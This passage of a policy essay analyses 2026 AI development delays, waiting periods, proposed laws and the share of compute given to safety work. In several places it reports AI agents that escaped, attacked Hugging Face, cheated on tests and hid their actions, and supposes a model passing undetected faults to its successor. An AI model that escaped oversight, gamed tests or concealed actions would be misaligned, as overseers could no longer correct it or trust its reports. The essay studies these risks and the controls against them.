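| Held release | Giving outsiders a finished model | Internal use of that model, and training of its successor |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to build more capable ones | Safety work with the new model, and all work with older ones |
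| General halt | All development of more capable models, at one company or everywhere | Use of existing models |

When security for model weights is behind schedule, postponing training is the only measure short of a halt that helps, because it keeps new weights from existing. A company that holds back a release gains time to improve its filters against misuse by customers, but a spy can still steal the finished model. A waiting period gives testers time to find a new model's faults before the model influences its successor.

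A delay can end on a set date or when the company meets a condition. Suppose Heron 2's maker began its nine-month project to protect the weights three months late, on 1 September 2026, and will finish on 1 June 2027. A six-week postponement would move pretraining from 1 March to 12 April, which is still seven weeks too early. A condition would avoid that problem, but someone at the company has to judge when it is met, and that person may be under pressure to end the delay.

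### The delays of 2026

OpenAI delayed training in August because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. On 18 August the company announced its two-week RL pause and the hold on its largest planned RL run. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

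After the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company later restored a restricted way to run code and reviewed workloads one by one before letting them resume. OpenAI also extended alignment training to more stages of its RL runs, for example by improving the reward models that score behaviour so that they detect more unsafe actions.

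Smaller training experiments and some work on Astra continued. Glaese said the company was committed to higher safety standards even when they affected the pace of its own development, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI says its second pause, the 11-day stop after the September escape, hurt it competitively.

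GPT-6.1 Astra, whose rollout OpenAI abandoned over safety concerns, is an example of a held release. OpenAI kept that version from the public but continued work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. The company says the delay did not follow an incident. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this and other voluntary measures as first steps toward rules he wants made law.

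Dozens of technical staff had already moved from the RL, pretraining and inference teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior leaders of capability research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse-detection classifiers improve.

Smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges this research will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If the transferred researchers stay in their new jobs after January, their move may matter more than the six weeks.

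### How a waiting period works

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but rating errors alone probably don't explain such a large rise. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement.

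Researchers will want to use a new model immediately because it is the most capable assistant they have, but testers know least about it then. Suppose Heron 2 has learned to cheat on tests in a way nobody has noticed. If it then writes code, training data and scoring programs for Heron 3, it could pass the fault on. Faster research would also leave less time to find the fault before Heron 3 starts work on its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that securing and monitoring AI systems becomes much more important if they can fully build their successors.

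Under Anthropic's trial, staff will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. During that time, they may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to set a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Anthropic's own wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

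The next model arrives later by less than the full waiting period, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs the company:

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

For example, if the new model would double the speed of research, a company that delays it by 14 days loses 7 days, because it could have done the same work in 7 days with the new model.

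| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The formula supports the comparison with control rods, since the same wait slows a company more when its models speed up research more. The formula assumes that research is what holds up the next model. If the company is waiting for a new data center anyway, the wait may not slow it at all.

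Testers gain the full 14 days in every case. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, so 14 would be a considerable improvement. But METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, and a similar study would need a wait like the one Amodei proposes for the law.

A legislator would have to close at least two loopholes. If the delay starts only when training ends, a company could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research before then. And if the rule applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could avoid it by advancing in many small steps.

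### Who decides what counts as safety work

Because safety work is exempt, someone has to distinguish it from capability research. Anthropic does this itself in its trial. Amodei wants the legal exemptions to be narrow, and the agency that controls the length of the wait could also rule on doubtful cases.

Many cases would be hard to classify. For example, a researcher might ask Heron 2 to find RL tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Fixing those tasks should make Heron 3 more honest, but also more capable, because it can then earn rewards only by doing the work properly. If Heron 2 finds a way to run monitors with less compute, the same method might also reduce the compute needed for RL.

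One workable rule would let staff use Heron 2 on both projects during the wait, but bar them from using the results in a capability run until the wait ends. A system like OpenAI's Control Room, which already checks whether each research job may use a model, could refuse any job without an approved safety purpose. An employee could still give a job a misleading label, so outside evaluators would need to read some of the records.

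### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the first of his two essays on 12 September. His argument has five main steps:

1. AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation.
2. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little economic damage, but more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.
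3. Developers can now use extra time well, because current models are capable enough to reveal what goes wrong when people build AI badly.
4. Giving up on AI would sacrifice its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states.
5. Developers should therefore keep going more slowly, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have taken enough time over each model.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled supports the first step, at least for one company. The second step is a forecast that nobody can test in advance. The July agents ran without the protections in OpenAI's products, so they are poor evidence about released models but better evidence about models in training, the ones a delay would affect.

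The third step matters most, because a delay improves safety only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not carry out cyberattacks or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

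Today's models already cheat, hide actions and attack outside systems, so researchers can at least study the right kinds of fault, though someone could still make the bacteria argument in 2028 about the models of 2026. It is harder to say whether researchers will get enough time. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one year.

Amodei's first essay proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The second, on 30 November, argues that voluntary measures are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. It sets out five principles for a US law covering only frontier companies:

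- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
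- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** No company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors until the wait ended.
- **Pacing.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed set capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers capability levels to a cap on the compute companies can use for capability research. He proposes no specific levels, leaving them to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, a US government body. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied with the law.

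These rules would fill the largest gap in current law by letting a regulator stop a training run even when the company considered the risk acceptable. But the regulator would face the same difficulties with vague thresholds and short notice that companies already have, and before pretraining it would have only a forecast to judge.

### OpenAI's argument for limits

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans. Altman and Brockman argue as follows:

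1. AI should give people more power over their lives and leave them in control of the future.
2. Even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it went far beyond what people can understand.
3. Society should therefore decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and can raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve.
4. Competition is useful, but a company that takes more precautions than its rivals loses ground and cannot tell whether they are doing the same.
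5. Developers therefore need common standards, and should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity. InfoCom reports that the conditions for passing the first limit would concern monitoring, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

The second step is puzzling if alignment means doing what people intend, since people could intend the system to stay under their control. A stronger version is that people cannot tell whether a system is aligned once they no longer understand its work. This fits the evidence better, since some of Astra's written reasoning revealed so little, and it also explains why monitoring should come first.

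Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future and thinks every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

Amodei wants Congress to set the rules and an agency to enforce them, while Altman and Brockman leave the government's role open. In September, however, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for binding safety requirements, and the company endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal.

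### The objection that the delays are too short

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 km/h to 85 only postpones the fall if the driver cannot see the edge.

Häggström also calculates how long Anthropic's 14-day wait could delay AI that nobody can stop. If that AI is six generations away, six waits add up to 84 days. He calls the assumptions behind this figure optimistic, including that no progress happens during the waits. If researchers keep working with older models and each new one doubles their speed, the delay falls to 42 days. Under the same conditions, six 90-day waits would delay it by 270 days.

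Amodei concedes that 14 days is much less than he wants in law, and describes Anthropic's measures as experiments that it may extend. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are so close to one another. Six weeks is a significant commercial sacrifice, but the time researchers need to solve a safety problem does not depend on how close the competition is.

The delays produced useful improvements, including isolated clusters and broader monitoring, which will remain in place for the next generation. A few weeks can be enough time to finish known tasks, but clearly not to solve alignment.

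### The objection that nobody can verify a delay

When OpenAI announced its two-week August pause, it did not answer questions about when the pause had begun, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Outsiders could not check how long the pause lasted or compare it with the company's original schedule. A company could also announce a delay to a run that was already late because its chips had not arrived.

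Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that an earlier Anthropic proposal on pausing was not a genuine call to slow down, and that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run, which counts against that view, but only moderately until the company shows what it would otherwise have done.

Amodei proposes that embedded evaluators verify that companies keep their commitments. The evaluators could see training schedules, job records and staff assignments that the public cannot. thezvi supports mandatory testing and audited risk reports but doubts they would have much force. He does not know how a law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game if they wanted to. A waiting period is easier to check than a risk report, because an evaluator can look up whether a particular model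 was used for a particular job before a certain date. The purpose of the job could still be disputed.

### Rivals and the two governments

The commercial objection to delay is that a careful company loses its lead to a careless one, which then sets the standard for everybody. Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's first essay, Musk in a three-word reply, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

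An agreement among competitors to limit their products might also break antitrust law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*. Congress is considering a bill that would give companies clearer protection when they work together on safety and security. A law that applied to every frontier company in the country would make such an agreement unnecessary.

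So far there is little sign that short delays ruin a company. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, though other news also affects a single day's price.

An American law would leave China free to continue. If American companies are six months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of the lead, and a one-year delay would put them six months behind. Amodei accepts the concern and wants to preserve the lead by tightening export controls on chips and limiting China's remote use of data centers. thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and is more doubtful than Amodei that China would advance the frontier much further after catching up.

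President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and said that whoever wins AI wins, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Two weeks after that essay, Trump signed an accord on safety controls with six companies, but it does not limit their pace of development. In *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, The Straits Times expects Trump's opposition to broad restrictions to bring him into conflict with the new Democratic Congress.

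The Chinese response was hostile too. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to chips. He could reply that the restrictions allow American companies to slow down, but that gives Beijing no reason to join. Amodei does mention one smaller step, the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

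### The objection that rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic and OpenAI have the money for tests, audits and secure data centers, but a new company may not, and it would face the full cost just as it caught up with them.

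Anthropic's lobbying gave critics more to object to. In October, a draft bill leaked that the company had promoted and that would have overridden state laws. One of its leading lobbyists later promised to revise it. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI argued that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes in his essays.

Both companies reply that the rules should cover only the few developers of the most powerful models. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and largely wary of the industry.

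The objection is stronger against some of Amodei's principles than others. Mandatory testing does favour large companies, but a waiting period mainly restricts whoever has just built the best model and gives others a chance to catch up. Legislators could reduce large companies' advantage by paying for tests with public money and having an agency, not the leading companies, write the standards.

### The case for stopping completely

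Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that outcome, whatever its competitors do. In his view, the possibility that someone else would cause the same disaster a few months later is no excuse.

The argument for delay is strong if disaster is likely and nobody can learn to prevent it by building AI carefully. It is weaker if careful developers can make AI much safer, because those who stopped building it would lose much of their ability to help. Anthropic used this reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause.

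Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. An agreement that included China would answer the concern about authoritarian states. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself has supported having the option of a verifiable global pause. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant countries took part.

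The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the sharpest public challenge to Anthropic's position, a statement released on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. Its signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said it was racing to build self-improving AI while warning others against it. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the organisers also cited the dropped promise. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

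The 26% figure supports the accusation that Anthropic is doing what it warns about. The statement does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, and the people who signed it disagree too much about AI to support the same remedy.

In his second essay, 12 days later, Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry toward better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes would work to some extent. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that people could not build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would know when it had reached that point.

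## The case for giving preparation more compute before scale-up

A developer can keep building new models and still change how much of its compute goes into preparing for them. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI far smarter than people, raised this choice when he resigned in May 2024, although compute was only part of what he asked for.

### What Leike asked for

Leike explained his decision in a series of posts on X. In one, he wrote that OpenAI should spend much more of its "bandwidth" preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and effects on society. In another, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

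The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* merged the two posts and reported that Leike wanted more "computing bandwidth" for preparing and securing the next generations. In an office, however, "bandwidth" usually means people's time and attention, and several subjects on Leike's list need engineers more than chips. In another post, quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, which also fits this broader reading.

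### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Leike's complaint about compute drew attention partly because OpenAI had publicly promised compute for alignment research. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, to try to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

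The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow if OpenAI acquired more. It included no schedule for how much the researchers would receive each year. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year.

Suppose OpenAI's total compute tripled every year from a starting level of 100 units:

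| Year of the pledge | Total compute | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI could have kept its promise under either interpretation while spending less than 1% of its compute on the problem by the fourth year.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to the promised amount. It got its compute from the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for additional "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. After Sutskever and Leike left, the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

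Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said the problems had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. But they all agreed the team received far less compute than OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI could argue that it pledged the compute to a problem rather than to a particular team, since the announcement expected many teams to contribute. It could not count safety work on products such as ChatGPT toward the pledge, because the announcement described that work as separate. The four years end in July 2027, so the company could in principle still keep its promise. If its compute grows as shown in the table, supplying all 80 units of the more generous version in the fourth year would take only 3% of that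 year's compute.

### The proposal for one-third

The month Leike resigned, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors made a larger demand in the journal *Science*. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

A company can spend a third of its research budget on safety without giving safety a third of its compute, because the budget also pays for staff. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research, with $2.4 billion going to compute and $600 million to staff. It must spend $1 billion on safety to meet the target. If half its staff work on safety, they account for $300 million, and the other $700 million would buy 29% of the compute. Even if every employee worked on safety, the company would need to give safety 17% of its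 compute, unless it paid for safety research elsewhere.

### Which preparation uses compute

| Work | What uses compute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Thousands of runs, some with many agents or long tasks | Realistic tests, and people to read the transcripts |
| Monitoring | Classifiers and reviewer models that run alongside the monitored model | Staff who respond to alerts and have authority to stop a job |
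| Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) | Recording and analysing internal activity across many examples | Researchers with good ideas, and access to the weights |
| Alignment training | Additional training and RL that reward good behaviour | Reliable ways to score behaviour |
| Automated safety research | Large numbers of agents, and the experiments they run | People who can tell whether the results are right |
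| Weight security | Very little | Engineers, hardware, buildings and stricter access rules |

Automated research could use the most compute. The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect the worst kinds of misalignment. Each of these models would need its own training run.

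Weight security benefits least from extra compute. The maker of Heron 2 needs nine months to protect its weights, and another million GPU-hours would not noticeably speed up the work. Anthropic improved its security in the spring of 2026 mainly by reassigning engineers.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that preparation should get more compute before scale-up depends on these premises:

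1. Preparation is short of compute.
2. Its present share is too small.
3. More compute would make the next generation safer.
4. The developer has to spend that compute before it scales up.
5. Outsiders can check the share.

A company could act on the first four in private. It needs the fifth if it wants others to believe its promise, or if a law is to require such a promise.

### Whether preparation is short of compute

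The Superalignment team is the best-documented case. It published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI was apparently still rationing compute two years later. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and that those not working on language models often received none, or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term foundational research still received most of the company's compute.

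That article is only indirect evidence about safety, because the teams it describes as neglected made image and video generators, while most safety research concerns language models. It does show that teams other than safety teams are also short of compute. Almost any researcher at a frontier company could use more chips, so a safety team needs to show more than that it wants them.

The failures of 2026 mostly had causes other than a lack of compute, such as poor communication between teams at OpenAI and confusion about when to stop a run. Apollo Research needed extra time with Astra much more than extra compute.

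The premise was therefore probably true of one important team in 2023 and 2024, but the public evidence for 2026 is weaker. A developer could settle the matter by publishing how often its safety teams ask for compute, how often they get it and how long they wait.

### Whether the present share is too small

Anthropic has published the clearest figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that AI developers disclose how they allocate compute, along with how much of their research AI performs and how well they oversee their agents. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the results for a sample week in July 2026:

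- About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work.
- Within the research that AI itself carried out, the figure was about 12%.

Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work and dates the sample to 13–20 July.

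Some reports misread the 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presented the 6% and 12% figures as a range for "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work.

Together, the figures show that AI-driven research cannot have used much more than half the research compute, because its safety projects alone would then have exceeded 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, the rest of Anthropic's research gave about 4% of its compute to safety.

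A third misunderstanding, found in the headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, is that AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to alignment. The article correctly explains that 20% is the extra compute OpenAI needs to monitor a running model. That figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI pledged in 2023.

Chen told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that 5 to 10% of OpenAI's compute had moved to safety. This is the increase in safety's share, not its total share, so if safety work had 5% before, it would now have 10 to 15%. The figure can be compared with Anthropic's only if both companies count the same work as safety and measure it against the same total.

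The safety share of compute in a single week can also be misleading. Suppose a company gives 6 units of compute to safety research and 94 to capability research, then pauses a training run that was using 40 of the 94. If those chips sit idle, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% (6 out of 60), although the amount of safety work hasn't changed.

Anthropic's 6% is far below one-third, but it is not necessarily too small. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to Infobae. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some of it relies more on human expertise. A pretraining run might use tens of millions of GPU-hours, while a team studying the resulting model's internal activity might need only a small fraction of that for a year's work.

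This is a good objection to any target that treats the two kinds of research as equals, but a weaker defence of 6%, because the need for compute depends on what researchers are trying to do. Reading transcripts takes very little, while training misaligned models to test a detection method may take a lot. Researchers who expect their requests for compute to fail may also choose projects that need less of it, which would make it look as if safety research inherently needs little compute.

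The share also doesn't show how much compute safety gets. If a company's compute tripled every year after 2023, giving safety 6% in 2026 would provide about eight times as much as giving it 20% in 2023. But some of the need grows too, because a company running 30,000 agents has far more activity to monitor than one running 300.

Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work involves several times as many people as the Superalignment team had when it ended. These people may do more for safety than a few additional percentage points of compute, especially if they work on security. But if, for example, 100 people joined 60 safety researchers sharing a fixed 6 units of compute, each person's portion would fall by more than 60%. If safety's share of Anthropic's compute is still about 6% next summer, either the new safety staff are doing work that needs little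 compute or they don't have enough.

### Whether more compute buys more safety

Extra compute helps most clearly with testing, because some faults appear only over thousands of runs. But each increase helps less than the last, and if the model recognises the test, even many more runs may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

More compute also helps companies search for weaknesses in their safeguards. If the maker of Heron 2 has 100 million GPU-hours a year on similar chips, it could run ten searches as large as the 200,000 GPU-hour one OpenAI ran on Astra's safeguards with 2% of that compute. Monitoring needs compute in proportion to the activity it covers, so a company that gives it too little has to leave some agents unwatched.

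Engineers can estimate how far ten times more compute will lower a model's loss, but they have no established formula for how much safer the next model would be if alignment research received ten times more compute. An alignment breakthrough might need a huge experiment, or it might need only a better idea.

Automated research could change this if agents can do useful alignment work, because a company could then turn compute into research without first hiring and training people. Anthropic's 12% is a small sign that this is already happening, since safety got a larger share of the research done by AI than of research as a whole. But people still have to check the results. A model that cheats on programming tests might also write a convincing safety study with a hidden flaw, and a thousand such studies would mostly add to reviewers' work.

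Another objection is that safety work can make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine a model's rewards, is a standard alignment method, and it also made chatbots much more useful. If extra safety compute brings the next generation forward by two months, that offsets some of the preparation time the compute was supposed to add.

The objection applies to some kinds of preparation more than others. Testing whether Heron 2 can build a weapon and attacking its sandbox do little to improve the model, while training it to follow instructions more faithfully produces a better product. A company worried about speeding up progress could put extra compute into tests, monitoring and containment first. It should still do some alignment training, because preparation is meant to prevent a capable model from ignoring its instructions.

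### Whether the compute has to come before scale-up

Some preparation has to happen before pretraining starts. The maker of Heron 2, for example, can use Heron 1 to attack the sandboxes, train the monitors and practise the tests.

Other work cannot be done until the stronger model exists. Nobody can measure Heron 2's hacking ability or honesty by studying Heron 1. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023, around the time of its 20% compute pledge, OpenAI saw the first results that gave it confidence in scaling up reasoning models. If the company had spent all of the promised compute in the next few months, it could have learned little about monitoring the written reasoning of models it had not yet built.

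Altman and Greg Brockman gave Leike a similar answer in 2024. They wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and Kahn describes their approach as emphasizing tests of models in development much more than theoretical work for future ones. This approach is sensible for finding faults in a particular model, but it is less helpful if fixing a fault takes a year of research, because the model will be ready long before the solution is.

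Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. He wants powerful, aligned models to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. He also warns against using this need as an excuse for recklessness.

The argument is strongest for a company whose rivals or attackers already have a better model. A company in the lead can use its existing model to defend against anything attackers have, and might gain more by running that model on more defensive work than by training its successor. Anyone who builds a stronger model for defence must also first establish that it is aligned, which requires preparation.

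Preparation needs compute before scale-up for containment, monitors and basic research, but it also needs compute during scale-up for tests. A developer could provide both by setting aside a reserve before the run begins. For instance, the maker of Heron 2 might commit 10 million GPU-hours on 1 March, with 4 million to use by 15 June and 6 million for work on later checkpoints. Safety teams could use the reserve without asking for permission, and capability teams could not draw on it. Without such a reserve, a safety team with a quarterly compute budget that found a serious problem in July might have to wait until October to investigate it. The Superalignment team's compute was not protected in this way.

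A pause does not automatically create a reserve of compute. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety in August. However, the company's figures, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, show that GPU allocation to its Astra models fell by 59.2% in the week after it restricted them. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

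These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Some of the reallocated chips may have gone to safety work on other models, since the figures show which models used the compute but not for what purpose. OpenAI concluded that compute stays valuable and shifts to other uses when new controls are introduced. A company that wants that compute to be used for preparation has to decide so in advance.

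### Whether outsiders can check the share

A company can raise its safety share by changing labels instead of changing its work. Suppose the maker of Heron 2 uses 100 million GPU-hours for research, including these three projects:

| Project | Million GPU-hours | Counts if it has any safety purpose | Counts if it is mainly for safety | Counts only if it barely helps capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
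| Tests of dangerous abilities | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training to stay within instructions | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repairing RL tasks that reward cheating | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| **Safety share** | | **15%** | **7%** | **4%** |

The company could truthfully report any of the three percentages. Anthropic's method resembles the one that produces the middle percentage, because it counts a project as capability work if the project serves both aims equally.

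Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that is hard to get around. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. The safest rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work, but then the company could not use its remaining compute to improve safety. They also suggest ignoring projects that use very little compute, since misclassifying them hardly affects the total.

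Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify the figures:

1. The company logs every job, including its GPU-hours, who owns it, and the code and data it uses.
2. AI systems and people classify the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capability research. It picks these at random, giving projects that use more compute a greater chance of selection.
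4. An independent auditor checks the report.

The random sample is a fairly strong check that takes little effort. If 10% of the supposedly harmless compute is capability work, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such project (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45%, but it rises quickly over several reports. The check works only if the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project from its description and records.

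Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand determined cheating. For example, a company might run capability research on someone else's chips, or employees might hide a project from their executives. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

An error of that size would matter much less for a limit on capability research than for a minimum on safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company today, capability research uses 64% of all compute, and research that doesn't improve capabilities uses 4%. A summary on their blog illustrates a cut in capability research from 64% to 19% (Larsen and Dean, 2026). If the error is 6% of all compute, an auditor could easily confirm that cut, but could not tell whether safety research had doubled from 4% to 8%.

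The example also shows why it matters whether a share is measured against all compute or only research compute. That 4% of all compute is about 6% of the company's research compute, close to Anthropic's figure. After the reallocation, research outside capabilities would have 11% of all compute but 37% of research compute, or more than one-third. Its share of research compute would grow about sixfold but its actual compute less than threefold, because most of the change in share comes from shrinking capability research.

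Nobody outside Anthropic has yet confirmed its 6% figure, which METR's study did not cover. Anthropic says it wants embedded evaluators to monitor figures of this kind. The evaluators could also review safety teams' compute requests and the reasons managers gave for refusing them, which a percentage doesn't show.

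## Who would give up the compute: a worked model

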